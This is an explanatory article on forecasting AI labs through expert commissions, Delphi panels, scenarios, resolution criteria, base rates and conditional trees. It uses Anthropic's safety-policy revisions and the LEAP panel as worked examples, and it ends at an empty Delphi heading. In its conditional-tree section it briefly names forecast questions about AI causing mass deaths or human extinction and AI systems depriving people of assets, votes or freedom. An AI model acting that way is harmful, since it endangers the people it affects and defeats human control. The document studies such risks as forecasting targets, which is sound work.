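# Forecasting AI Labs and Their Systems with Expert Panels and Scenarios

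## What is forecast about an AI lab, and by which methods

An AI lab is a company or institute, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time. Forecasting a lab means estimating what will happen in and around it, such as who will run it, what it will build and release, which laws will bind it, and whether a rival will overtake it. Governments, customers, investors and the lab's own staff routinely act on such guesses but mostly don't write them down. Forecasters have two ways to make these guesses available for others to inspect. They can question a group of experts by a set procedure, or write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of possible futures. Military planners, oil companies and science ministries used both methods long before AI labs existed.

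### Inside and outside the lab

A lab's internal conditions, which it largely controls, are its people, culture, decision rules, technology and spending. Its external conditions are laws, state involvement, competitors, capital, chips and public opinion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mention several kinds of cases in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND.

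Take personnel. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, lack what human-level intelligence needs, and he proposed a different design. Meta was building such models. A forecaster at the time might have asked whether he would still hold the post four years later. (He does not; he left to found a company.)

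A lab's culture is harder to see from outside. In 2025 Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to LM Arena, a public leaderboard of chatbots. The version it released to the public was substantially different. Critics accused Meta of manipulating the ranking, but they couldn't tell whether the submission reflected a settled habit or one team's haste. A forecast of what Meta would do next time depends on which it was.

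An example for technology is OpenAI's February 2026 statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". If models do a growing share of the work on their successors, a lab's pace depends less on how many researchers it can hire.

Outside the lab, forecasts can cover regulation and competition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set federal policy on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. The plan does not yet bind any company, so the question to forecast is which parts will become binding rules, and when. Among competitors, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each briefly claimed the top place on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems.

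Conditions inside and outside a lab affect each other. Sarma and colleagues expect individual labs to be reluctant to develop or share measures of how far AI automates their own research, because they face competitive pressure and fear regulators and bad publicity. Competition thus changes what management agrees to measure and disclose, which in turn affects regulation, since a regulator who lacks the figures will write a different law. Competition can also affect spending. A firm may invest heavily because it has concluded that transformative AI is near, or because it would lose too much if a competitor got there first. The budget looks the same in both cases, so it is poor evidence of what the firm believes.

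Forecasts can affect the labs they describe. Optimistic ones attract money and talent and may hasten what they predict. The RAND review cites Moore's law as a precedent. It began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became the baseline for the industry's planning. Gordon Moore himself thought it more or less self-fulfilling, because every firm understood that it would fall behind its competitors if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted. Similarly, managers at a lab who read that a competitor will release a system in March may well change their own release date.

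### Why forecasters rely on judgement

Forecasters can extend a trend when they have a long and regular series of data. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and projecting that trend requires little judgment. No such series exists for a lab's leadership or internal rules. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and there are few other labs to compare them with.

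A base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, is unreliable when there are few cases to count. Suppose that five labs have existed for eight years each, and that boards have dismissed a chief executive twice in that time. The base rate is then 2 in 40 lab-years, or 5 per cent a year. One more dismissal would raise it to 7.5 per cent and one fewer would lower it to 2.5 per cent, so a single event changes the estimate by half. The estimate also assumes that a research institute of 2016 is comparable with a company of 2026, which may not be true.

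Secrecy is the other reason, and probably the more serious one for AI labs. Whether AI is speeding up AI research bears on nearly every other question about a lab's future, but Sarma and colleagues find that the most informative data on it are proprietary. These data include internal productivity metrics, commit logs (the running record of changes to a company's code) and analyses of the research pipeline. The public evidence is largely testimony from researchers at frontier labs, who have an incentive to stress how much their systems contribute.

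Even honest testimony can mislead. The evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers used the AI coding tools of early 2025. They were 19 per cent slower with the tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The tools have since changed a great deal, so the 19 per cent figure is not evidence about today's tools, but the gap between perceived and measured speed should worry anyone who relies on interviews with lab staff. Sarma and colleagues would like labs to share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium. They think outsiders who rely on indirect signs will estimate the degree of automation far less accurately.

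So forecasters ask people who know the field, but those people may not forecast well. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Their result concerns a distant and badly defined event, and it may not hold for a question such as whether a named lab will publish a safety report by June. It is still a good reason to collect forecasts through a structured procedure rather than by asking experts informally.

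### Commission, Delphi and scenario

Of these procedures, the expert commission is the closest to ordinary committee work. The Ukrainian course slides *Групові методи оцінки політичної ситуації* ("Group methods of assessing the political situation") define it as a group of experts who discuss one specific problem at a round table to reconcile their opinions and reach a joint judgement. According to the slides, its weakness is that such groups mostly seek compromise. For example, if five of nine experts are sure that a government will take control of a lab within ten years and four are sure that it won't, they might agree to forecast "growing state involvement", a view that none of them held and that hardly any event could refute.

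Соколов, Гохберг and colleagues (2026) describe situational analysis, a method similar to the commission, in *Форсайт*, a handbook of foresight methods from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. They reserve it for international politics. Three to five people prepare an analytical script, some 25 to 30 specialists assess it individually and then together over one or more days, and a final document critically summarizes their assessments. This leaves more room for dissent than a joint verdict, though Соколов and colleagues warn that the chair can sway the discussion too much.

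The Delphi method gathers experts' judgments without a face-to-face meeting. Researchers at RAND devised it in the 1950s, and experts used it early on to estimate the likelihood and intensity of enemy attacks. Соколов and colleagues credit Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon, whose 1964 study made the method widely known; Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher had worked on it with Helmer before that. *Групові методи оцінки політичної ситуації* lists three features that distinguish it from ordinary group work. The experts stay anonymous to one another, so anyone can change an answer without announcing it. Each round builds on the results of the previous one. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median with the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.

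Suppose that seven experts estimate how many months will pass before a certain lab releases its next major model, and answer 6, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36 and 60. The median is 18 and the quartiles are 9 and 36. The organiser asks the experts who said 6 and 60 for their reasons, sends those reasons to everyone without names, and puts the question again. Perhaps the expert at 60 knows of a shortage of chips that the others had overlooked, in which case the median should rise. Perhaps nobody is persuaded, and the spread stays as it was. Both outcomes are informative, and a commission's single verdict would have hidden the difference between them. (How to choose such experts, and how the procedure fails, are large subjects of their own.)

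Governments adopted Delphi for national science policy. Japan ran its first national Delphi survey in 1970, and in its 2019 survey it asked some 5,300 experts about 702 topics over five months. Nobody can run a survey that large about a particular AI lab, because the people who know how it reaches its decisions may number in the dozens, and most of them work there.

A panel can also make forecasts repeatedly. In 1946 the American journalist Joseph Livingston asked 50 economists for forecasts six months, one year and two years ahead, and he repeated the survey every six months until his death in 1989. Соколов and colleagues describe it as the longest continuous expert panel. Its nearest counterpart for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which published its first results in November 2025. Unlike a single survey about a distant date, repeated surveys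 accumulate forecasts whose target dates have passed.

Scenarios also began at RAND. Herman Kahn brought the word into planning there in the 1950s, in studies of nuclear strategy, where there were no past cases to count. The business version is associated with the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack persuaded management to prepare scenarios of possible shocks to the oil market. According to Соколов and colleagues, Shell was readier for the 1973 shock than its competitors, which had to revise their budgets and investment plans in a hurry, and it rose into the world's ten largest oil and gas companies. People who teach scenario planning like to tell this story, but it is a single success, and it doesn't show how many companies prepared for shocks that never came.

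Wack's team knew its own company well but was unsure about the world outside. Someone forecasting an AI lab from outside is unsure about both the lab and the world around it, so the scenarios must include guesses about the lab's internal workings too. The handbook's definition allows for this, since it describes a scenario as an account of an object's future states based on the external and internal factors that shape its alternative paths.

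### A probability or a story

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability for a stated event by a stated date, such as "a 15 per cent chance that this lab replaces its chief executive before the end of next year". Over many such forecasts, one can check whether the events a forecaster gave a 15 per cent chance happened about 15 per cent of the time. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible course of events. It may or may not carry a probability, and it has not failed just because the events it describes never happen.

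People confuse the two because a good scenario feels likely. Adding detail strengthens that feeling, even though it makes the scenario less likely to occur. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of occurring once the earlier steps have occurred. The chance that all five occur is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, although no single step would seem doubtful to a reader.

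Probability forecasts and scenarios serve different decisions. Suppose a software firm depends on one lab's model. Preparing a second supplier would cost $100,000, and a sudden withdrawal of the model would cost the firm $1 million if it had not prepared. If preparation would avert the whole loss, it is worth paying for when the probability of withdrawal exceeds the cost divided by the loss, here 10 per cent. Forecasts of 4 per cent and 25 per cent therefore lead to opposite choices, and the firm could not make this choice from a scenario alone, however detailed. But the firm may also want to know what it would do if the lab's government took control of the lab and cut off foreign customers, an event for which nobody has a trustworthy probability. A scenario can still show which contracts, data and staff the firm would need on the day, and whether its present plans would work.

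Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its odds. They add that a minister learns little from a bare probability of 20 per cent about whether any action would change it, and so recommend conditional questions, which ask how likely an event is if a given policy is adopted. This advice is sensible for the date of human-level AI, since some predicted dates have passed and none has yet proved right, but it is too modest for many questions about labs. Whether a lab will change its chief executive or publish its next safety policy within a year will be known when the year ends, and skilled forecasters have a useful record on such short-term, well-specified questions.

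Соколов and colleagues say that a set of scenarios should be realistic, mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. They also note that authors usually describe two to five scenarios, though there may be far more real possibilities. So small a set can cover every possibility only if each scenario stands for a broad class of futures, such as "the state takes control" and "the state does not". Once the author adds names and dates, the set no longer covers everything, and the scenarios' probabilities need not add up to one.

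### What the field has forecast so far

Very little of this forecasting is about the labs as organisations. Sarma and colleagues survey expert polls, prediction markets, models based on computing power and trend extrapolation, nearly all of which are used to predict when a capability will arrive. That capability is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define primarily as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

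The review has its own limits. Its authors do not call it systematic, and they used only public material. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the prose, which the authors then checked and revised. This is odd, because the authors want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It casts little doubt on the review's broad picture of the field, which anyone can check against the published surveys and models.

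Sarma and colleagues say that most methods forecast the demonstration of a capability, rather than its wide deployment or its effects on society. This contrast does not concern the conduct of companies, but their scheme shows where company decisions matter. A capability most likely exists first within the firm that developed it and reaches the public after a delay that may depend on law, regulation or strategy. During that delay, someone at the lab decides whether to release the system, sell it, keep it for internal research or hold it back, and outsiders may learn of the capability only when that decision is made. A survey question about the year of AGI does not cover this interval. Forecasting it would require asking who makes the decision, under what rules, and which competitors and officials they take into account.

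## Turning a lab's conditions into questions that can be answered

Whether a lab will hold back a dangerous model depends on who decides and under what rules, but a forecaster can't usefully ask a panel whether a lab "has good rules". Two people who both worry that a company is becoming careless may watch the same events for two years and still disagree about whether they were right. To prevent this, forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging the outcome of a question. A question resolves yes if the event described in the criteria happens by the deadline, and no if it doesn't.

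### From a worry to a question

One worry is that AI systems will take over a lab's own research. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to reassess their assumptions when concrete triggers occur, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. This is more precise than "when things speed up", but nobody could yet settle whether it had happened. A lab could get three different percentages by counting lines of code, staff hours or finished experiments, and people could still disagree about what "substantially" means for each.

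To turn a lab's condition into a question, the writer chooses an event that an outsider could observe, sets a threshold and a deadline, and names the source that will be used to resolve the question. Anthropic has done part of this work in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI research and development (R&D) at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that this could have been read as doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and that version 3.1 makes clear that it means the rate of progress.

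A first draft of the question might then read: "Will Anthropic announce by 31 December 2026 that it has met its AI R&D threshold?" This draft has an event, a threshold, a date and a source, but it would have caused a dispute in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. On 10 November it amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the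 direction of the company's research. The question would resolve no if it relied on system cards and yes if it relied on the prospectus.

The definition may also change while the question is open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on an updated threshold for automating AI R&D. A safer draft would read: "Will Anthropic state, in a system card published by 31 December 2026, that a model it has released meets the AI R&D threshold, as version 3.1 of its policy defines it?" This question is narrower than the original worry, and it depends on Anthropic noticing that progress has sped up. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised faster progress at once and might fail to recognise it in time in future.

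*Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), gave its question writers a template for choosing between such drafts. The writers drafted several versions and compared how much of the original concern each one captured, how easily someone could settle it, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They also looked for false positives, in which a question resolves yes although the concern has not come true, and for false negatives. If the answer was nearly certain either way, they moved the threshold, because little can be learned from such a question.

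A broadly worded question can easily produce a false positive. In its review of the RSP's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than the policy allowed. The question "Will Anthropic fail to comply with its safety policy?" would have resolved yes on that delay alone.

### Indicators for five conditions

The table lists some indicators a writer could start from. An indicator is only a sign of the condition, and a lab that knows outsiders are watching it can often improve the indicator without changing the condition itself.

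| Condition | Indicator | Who publishes it | How it can mislead, or how a lab can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Departure of a named executive or team leader | The lab, the person, the press | The lab may keep the person on as an "adviser"; outsiders notice only well-known leavers |
| Personnel | Open posts, by team | The lab's careers page | One advertisement may stand for twenty hires or for none |
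| Culture | Changes to the published safety policy | The lab | The text can change while conduct stays the same, and the reverse |
| Culture | Safety goals met by their target date | The lab | The lab picks the goals and grades itself |
| Culture | Releases postponed on safety grounds | The lab, the press | A lab can cite safety when a product is late for other reasons |
| Technology | Score on a fixed benchmark | Developers and independent testers | Scores reach the ceiling; test questions leak into training data |
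| Technology | Length of task that a model completes unaided | METR | Estimates become unreliable when models outgrow the longest test tasks |
| Technology | A capability threshold that the lab declares met | The lab | The lab may avoid a declaration that would oblige it to add costly safeguards |
| Regulation | Date on which a law's duties begin | Official journals, legislatures | Legislators may postpone the date; an agency may not enforce the law |
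| Regulation | Formal investigations and penalties | Regulators, courts | Agencies may keep an inquiry confidential for months |
| Competition | Time a rival takes to match the lab's best score | Independent leaderboards | A lab can submit a version that it never releases |
| Competition | Revenue | Company filings, leaks to the press | An "annualised" figure may be one good month multiplied by twelve |
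| Competition | Planned capital spending | Quarterly reports | Firms revise their plans, and may announce them partly to impress investors |

Benchmarks are the most popular of these indicators and probably the quickest to stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so one may no longer measure progress by the time a question with a three-year deadline resolves. They recommend combining several imperfect signals. This works best when the signals come from different publishers, since a lab can shape everything it publishes. Such signals are easy to find for regulation and competition but not for culture, because nearly all the evidence about culture comes from the lab.

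### Will a commitment to safety weaken?

"Will this lab's commitment to safety weaken?" can't be resolved as worded, but it can be split into questions about senior departures, delayed releases and the published safety policy, which may well have different answers.

For departures, the writer should list specific people on the day the question opens, such as the ten who lead the lab's safety and security teams, and ask whether at least four will have left a year later. Without a list, someone will argue afterwards about who counted as senior. The writer should also compare departures with those among other staff. If four of the ten leave, and so do 40 of the lab's 100 other senior staff, the departures are weak evidence about safety. A share offering alone could produce that pattern, because staff can then sell their shares and leave. The criteria should not require leavers to give safety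 as their reason, since some may have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, so silence from former staff may mean something different at a lab that makes no such promise.

Delayed releases are harder to interpret. A lab that postpones nothing all year may be careless, or it may have built nothing dangerous. A conditional question helps: "If the lab declares during 2027 that a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds, will it hold that model back for at least 30 days to add safeguards?" If the lab declares nothing, the question is void and isn't scored. But the lab controls whether the condition is met. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI,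 reports that one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Claims about past restraint are also hard to count. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A forecaster could use this claim only with a list of models and dates.

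The safety goals in Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap are almost ready to use as forecasting questions. One goal, set on 19 February 2026 and listed in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme together. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This is a real, dated result, but Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and judged the outcome; Williams and Freund describe this sort of reporting as a company grading its own homework. Anthropic had also expressed "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal, which might mean 55 per cent or 80 per cent, so nobody can score the prediction.

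### The pause pledge as a test case

The safety policy is the easiest of the three to check, since Anthropic publishes every version. The company described earlier versions as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

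Suppose that a forecaster had wanted to ask about this in advance. The question might have read as follows.

> Between 1 June 2025 and 31 May 2026, will Anthropic put into effect a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removes the general requirement to halt training or deployment until the necessary safeguards are in place? The question resolves according to the text on Anthropic's policy page. Keeping the requirement only for situations defined by competitors' conduct counts as removing it. Version 2.2's existing exception for competitors does not count as removal, and neither do changes to capability thresholds.

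This resolves yes on 24 February 2026. Other wordings, all of which sound like the same question, give other results for the same period.

| Wording | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will the policy cease to contain any promise to delay a model? | No | Version 3.0 keeps two such promises, both dependent on competitors |
| Will Anthropic lower the safeguards it already applies? | No | It kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3 |
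| Will Anthropic abandon an unconditional pledge to pause? | Disputed | The old pledge already had an exception |
| Will Anthropic release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable? | Unsettled by the policy | The question concerns conduct |

The two surviving promises are in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it will also delay until it matches their standard. Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

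The disputed row comes from a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. A strict reader would therefore conclude that the company had no unconditional pledge to abandon. But thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

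Relying on press coverage wouldn't have avoided the problem. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had removed the clause, and cited the company's statement to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by the commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described a narrower change, that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. A moderator could resolve the question as "abandoned" based on the first article or "qualified" based on the second.

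A question's opening date can also affect how it resolves. On 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. A question opened on 1 May 2025 about whether Anthropic would weaken any safety commitment could have resolved yes within two weeks, nine months before the change people now remember.

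A yes on the pause pledge is evidence about culture, but I wouldn't put the weight on it that some critics do.

Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the new text changed their expectations of its conduct less than it changed other people's. However, Amodei reports that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and a forecaster who tracked only the pledge would have missed it.

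### Base rates when labs are few and young

To choose a probability, the forecaster of June 2025 would naturally start with a base rate, which requires a reference class, the set of past cases to count. The closest class is Anthropic's own revisions. By 1 June 2025 Anthropic had revised the policy three times in about 1.7 years, or 1.76 times a year. If revisions arrive at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r), here about 83 per cent.

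Most revisions don't remove a central pledge, though, and none of those three did. Three cases are too few to justify a probability of zero, so a common correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 5. The expected number of pledge-removing revisions in a year is then 1.76 × 0.2, or about 0.35, and the chance of at least one is about 30 per cent.

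Now suppose the question had been about weakening any commitment at all. Two of the three revisions arguably did that, since version 2.0 widened the exception for competitors and version 2.2 narrowed the security standard. Laplace's rule gives 3 in 5, and the same calculation comes to about 65 per cent. The history is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the event is worded.

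Young organisations also change their habits. Anthropic issued five more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the last of which was version 3.4 (2026). Forecasters using a rate of 1.76 a year would have expected fewer than one in that period.

A broader class gives more cases. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and a researcher could examine every version of all 12. But many of the companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. If one company's decision prompts the others', the 12 provide much less evidence than 12 independent cases would. Voluntary pledges in older industries are more independent but less similar to this case.

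Forecasters can combine a narrow class with a broad one. In the earlier example, boards had dismissed a chief executive twice in 40 lab-years, a rate of 5 per cent a year. Suppose that large technology companies dismiss theirs at 3 per cent a year, and that the forecaster trusts this broad class as much as the narrow one. The broad class then counts as another 40 years with 1.2 dismissals, and the combined rate is 3.2 in 80, or 4 per cent. One more dismissal at a lab would add 1.25 percentage points, half as much as it would on the labs' record alone. How far to trust the broad class is a matter of judgement. Forecasters do best to choose the classes and make that judgement before counting, because a forecaster who counts first can usually find a class to support the number they already had in mind.

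### Conditional trees

Even a well-worded question is of little use if no possible answer would change anyone's view of the lab. McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees to find questions whose answers would matter. A tree leads to an "ultimate question" about a distant outcome. Its branches are earlier events, each with a probability, that would make that outcome more or less likely.

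Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then proposed events that would considerably change that probability, each of which they considered at least 10 per cent likely. These events usually followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs. At first the interviewers fixed the dates at 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these worked poorly for people who expected rapid progress, so later interviewees chose their own. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone who supplied one of the most valuable questions.

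The researchers thought writing resolution criteria was a poor use of experts' interview time, so a separate team turned the experts' suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each, and a shorter list went to a longer survey at about 20 minutes a question. Respondents estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

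McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is the expected change in the respondent's belief from learning the answer. A question scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen, even if it would greatly change the forecast, or if the event is likely but would barely change it.

The calculation works equally well for a lab. Suppose our forecaster of June 2025 gives a 20 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, a government will order Anthropic to withdraw a released model on safety grounds. They take the 30 per cent chance that the company will drop its pause pledge, and think that this would raise the chance of an order to 35 per cent. The forecast if the pledge survives follows from the other numbers:

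(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.35) / 0.70 = 0.136

A yes would therefore move the forecast up by 15 points, and a no would move it down by about 6. On average it would move by 9 points.

McCaslin and colleagues used a measure from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in place of percentage points. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This comes to 0.088 bits for a yes and 0.020 for a no. Weighting these by their probabilities, 30 and 70 per cent, gives a value of information of 0.041 bits. A question that settled the matter would be worth 0.722 bits, the whole uncertainty in a 20 per cent forecast, so this one would remove about 5.6 per cent of it. A question about an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening that would raise the forecast to 90 per cent would remove only 2.3 per cent, even though the event sounds far more important.

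Few questions in the AI risk study did as well as that. The best, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, removed 6.3 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The second best, about AI systems depriving many people of things such as assets, votes or freedom of movement, removed 3.6 per cent. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten, the best of which scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

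This is encouraging, but the comparison was fairly easy to win because people on the platforms had not chosen their questions to shed light on extinction. The samples were also tiny, so one strong opinion could put a question at the top. The quick screening was also unreliable. A question about AI systems making purchases autonomously, picked at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. The score measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

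The interviews also drew attention away from organisations. Social, political and economic questions made up 24 per cent of the experts' set, against 33 per cent on the platforms, while questions about concrete harms made up 20 per cent, against 7. This is to be expected when the ultimate question is about extinction. Someone who wants to learn about a lab would do better to make the ultimate question about an event at that lab, preferably one due within three or four years, so that the forecaster can check whether the intermediate answers pointed the right way. A smaller exercise would also be enough. The researchers found their own process very laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

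## Choosing, questioning and combining a panel of experts

A panel's published probability depends on who took part, what they learned from one another, and how the organiser combined their answers. For example, an engineer at the lab, a lawyer who follows AI legislation and a retired civil servant with an excellent forecasting record would each take a different approach to the earlier question of whether a lab that declares a model risky will hold it back for at least 30 days.

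### Whom to ask

Employees know the most about the lab, including how long its safety testing usually takes, who makes the final decision on a release, and whether a launch date has already slipped. They are also the least free to answer, because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements and many own shares whose value depends on the events in question. An employee who already knows the outcome can only leak it, decline to answer, or give a number they don't believe. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge soon goes out of date, and those who left in anger may be the most eager to take part. An organiser can also ask current staff about the industry in general, where they have fewer secrets to keep.

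People who know a lab well may still forecast it badly. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cite evidence that experts are better at judging how things stand than at predicting how they will change. They also describe a study in which 80 per cent of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or better, although as few as 33 per cent of new businesses survived. A lab manager may be just as hopeful about their own project. Rowe and Wright recommend asking for frequencies instead of probabilities. A question such as "Of ten models that large labs declared risky, how many would they hold back for 30 days?" makes the manager think about other labs' conduct as well.

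Policy specialists know which bills have the votes and which agencies have the staff to enforce them. Those who work for organisations that campaign for a bill may overrate its chances. Scholars of organisations study how companies replace their leaders, reorganise, and keep or drop voluntary promises under competition. They can supply base rates from aviation or the chemical industry, which an AI engineer has little reason to know. Superforecasters have no special knowledge of labs, but they are practised at starting from a base rate, adjusting it to the case and stating the result as a number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also spent longer than experts on LEAP's first three surveys, with a median of 90 minutes per survey compared with 44.

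LEAP is a good model for recruiting a panel. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also took part. The organisers worked mainly from lists, such as those of the most-cited authors in the field, contributors to leading models and research staff at policy institutes. An organiser in a hurry tends to invite acquaintances instead. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique for RAND, Sackman (1974) warned that such panels think alike and often have an interest in promoting their own field. The AI policy field is small enough for his warning to apply.

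Even LEAP recruited few employees of the leading labs. They made up 18 per cent of the people it invited but only 8 per cent of those who responded. Of the 339 experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. To correct for the low response, Murphy and colleagues gave lab employees' answers more weight, raising their share to 16 per cent, but the results changed little. The correction works only if the employees who answered resemble those who didn't. This is plausible for a question about how many Americans will use AI at work, but much less so for one about whether their own employer will postpone a model, because the people who know most about that have the best reasons to stay silent.

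LEAP has no separate category for scholars of organisations, which is reasonable for a panel that mostly forecasts capabilities, adoption and social effects. A panel on a single lab should include some, and it can be far smaller. Rowe and Wright suggest five to 20 people with different specialities, and they mention two experiments that found no clear difference in accuracy between panels of three to 11 members. The panel might consist of four former employees of different labs, three policy specialists, three scholars of organisations and five superforecasters. Fifteen people are too few to show how groups such as policy specialists and superforecasters differ in general, but the panel is not meant to compare them.

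Panelists need an incentive to forecast carefully. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a year of surveys and adds prizes for accuracy, awarded by a proper scoring rule, under which people score best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Prizes help less when a panelist owns shares in the lab, because a research budget can't fund prizes big enough to outweigh a large holding. The organiser should ask about such holdings and publish the forecast with and without the panelists who have them.

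### The open commission

In an open commission, the chair circulates the question and a file of evidence, and the members read both before they meet. At the meeting, each member gives an opinion, they argue, and someone drafts a judgement that all of them can sign. Discussion is the quickest way to correct a misunderstanding. The lawyer may assume that the 30 days include the lab's routine testing, while a former employee knows that the lab finishes it before declaring anything. They can settle this in a minute of conversation, but perhaps neither would think to mention it in a questionnaire.

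The usual failures are compromise and deference to rank, which an organiser can detect by collecting private estimates before and after the meeting, though a reader can't detect them from the agreed text. For example, eight members might privately write down 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 35 per cent and the chair 60, after which the commission reports a chance of "about 50 per cent", higher than anyone but the chair believed. If the chair knew something important, the minutes should contain it and the members' private estimates after the meeting should stay near 50. If those estimates drift back towards 20, the members signed out of deference.

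Compromise shows up as an agreed figure between two clusters of private estimates, such as 45 per cent when half the members say 10 and half say 80. A chair can reduce both problems by asking junior members to speak first, waiting until the end to give an estimate, and letting a minority attach its own number.

### The Delphi method

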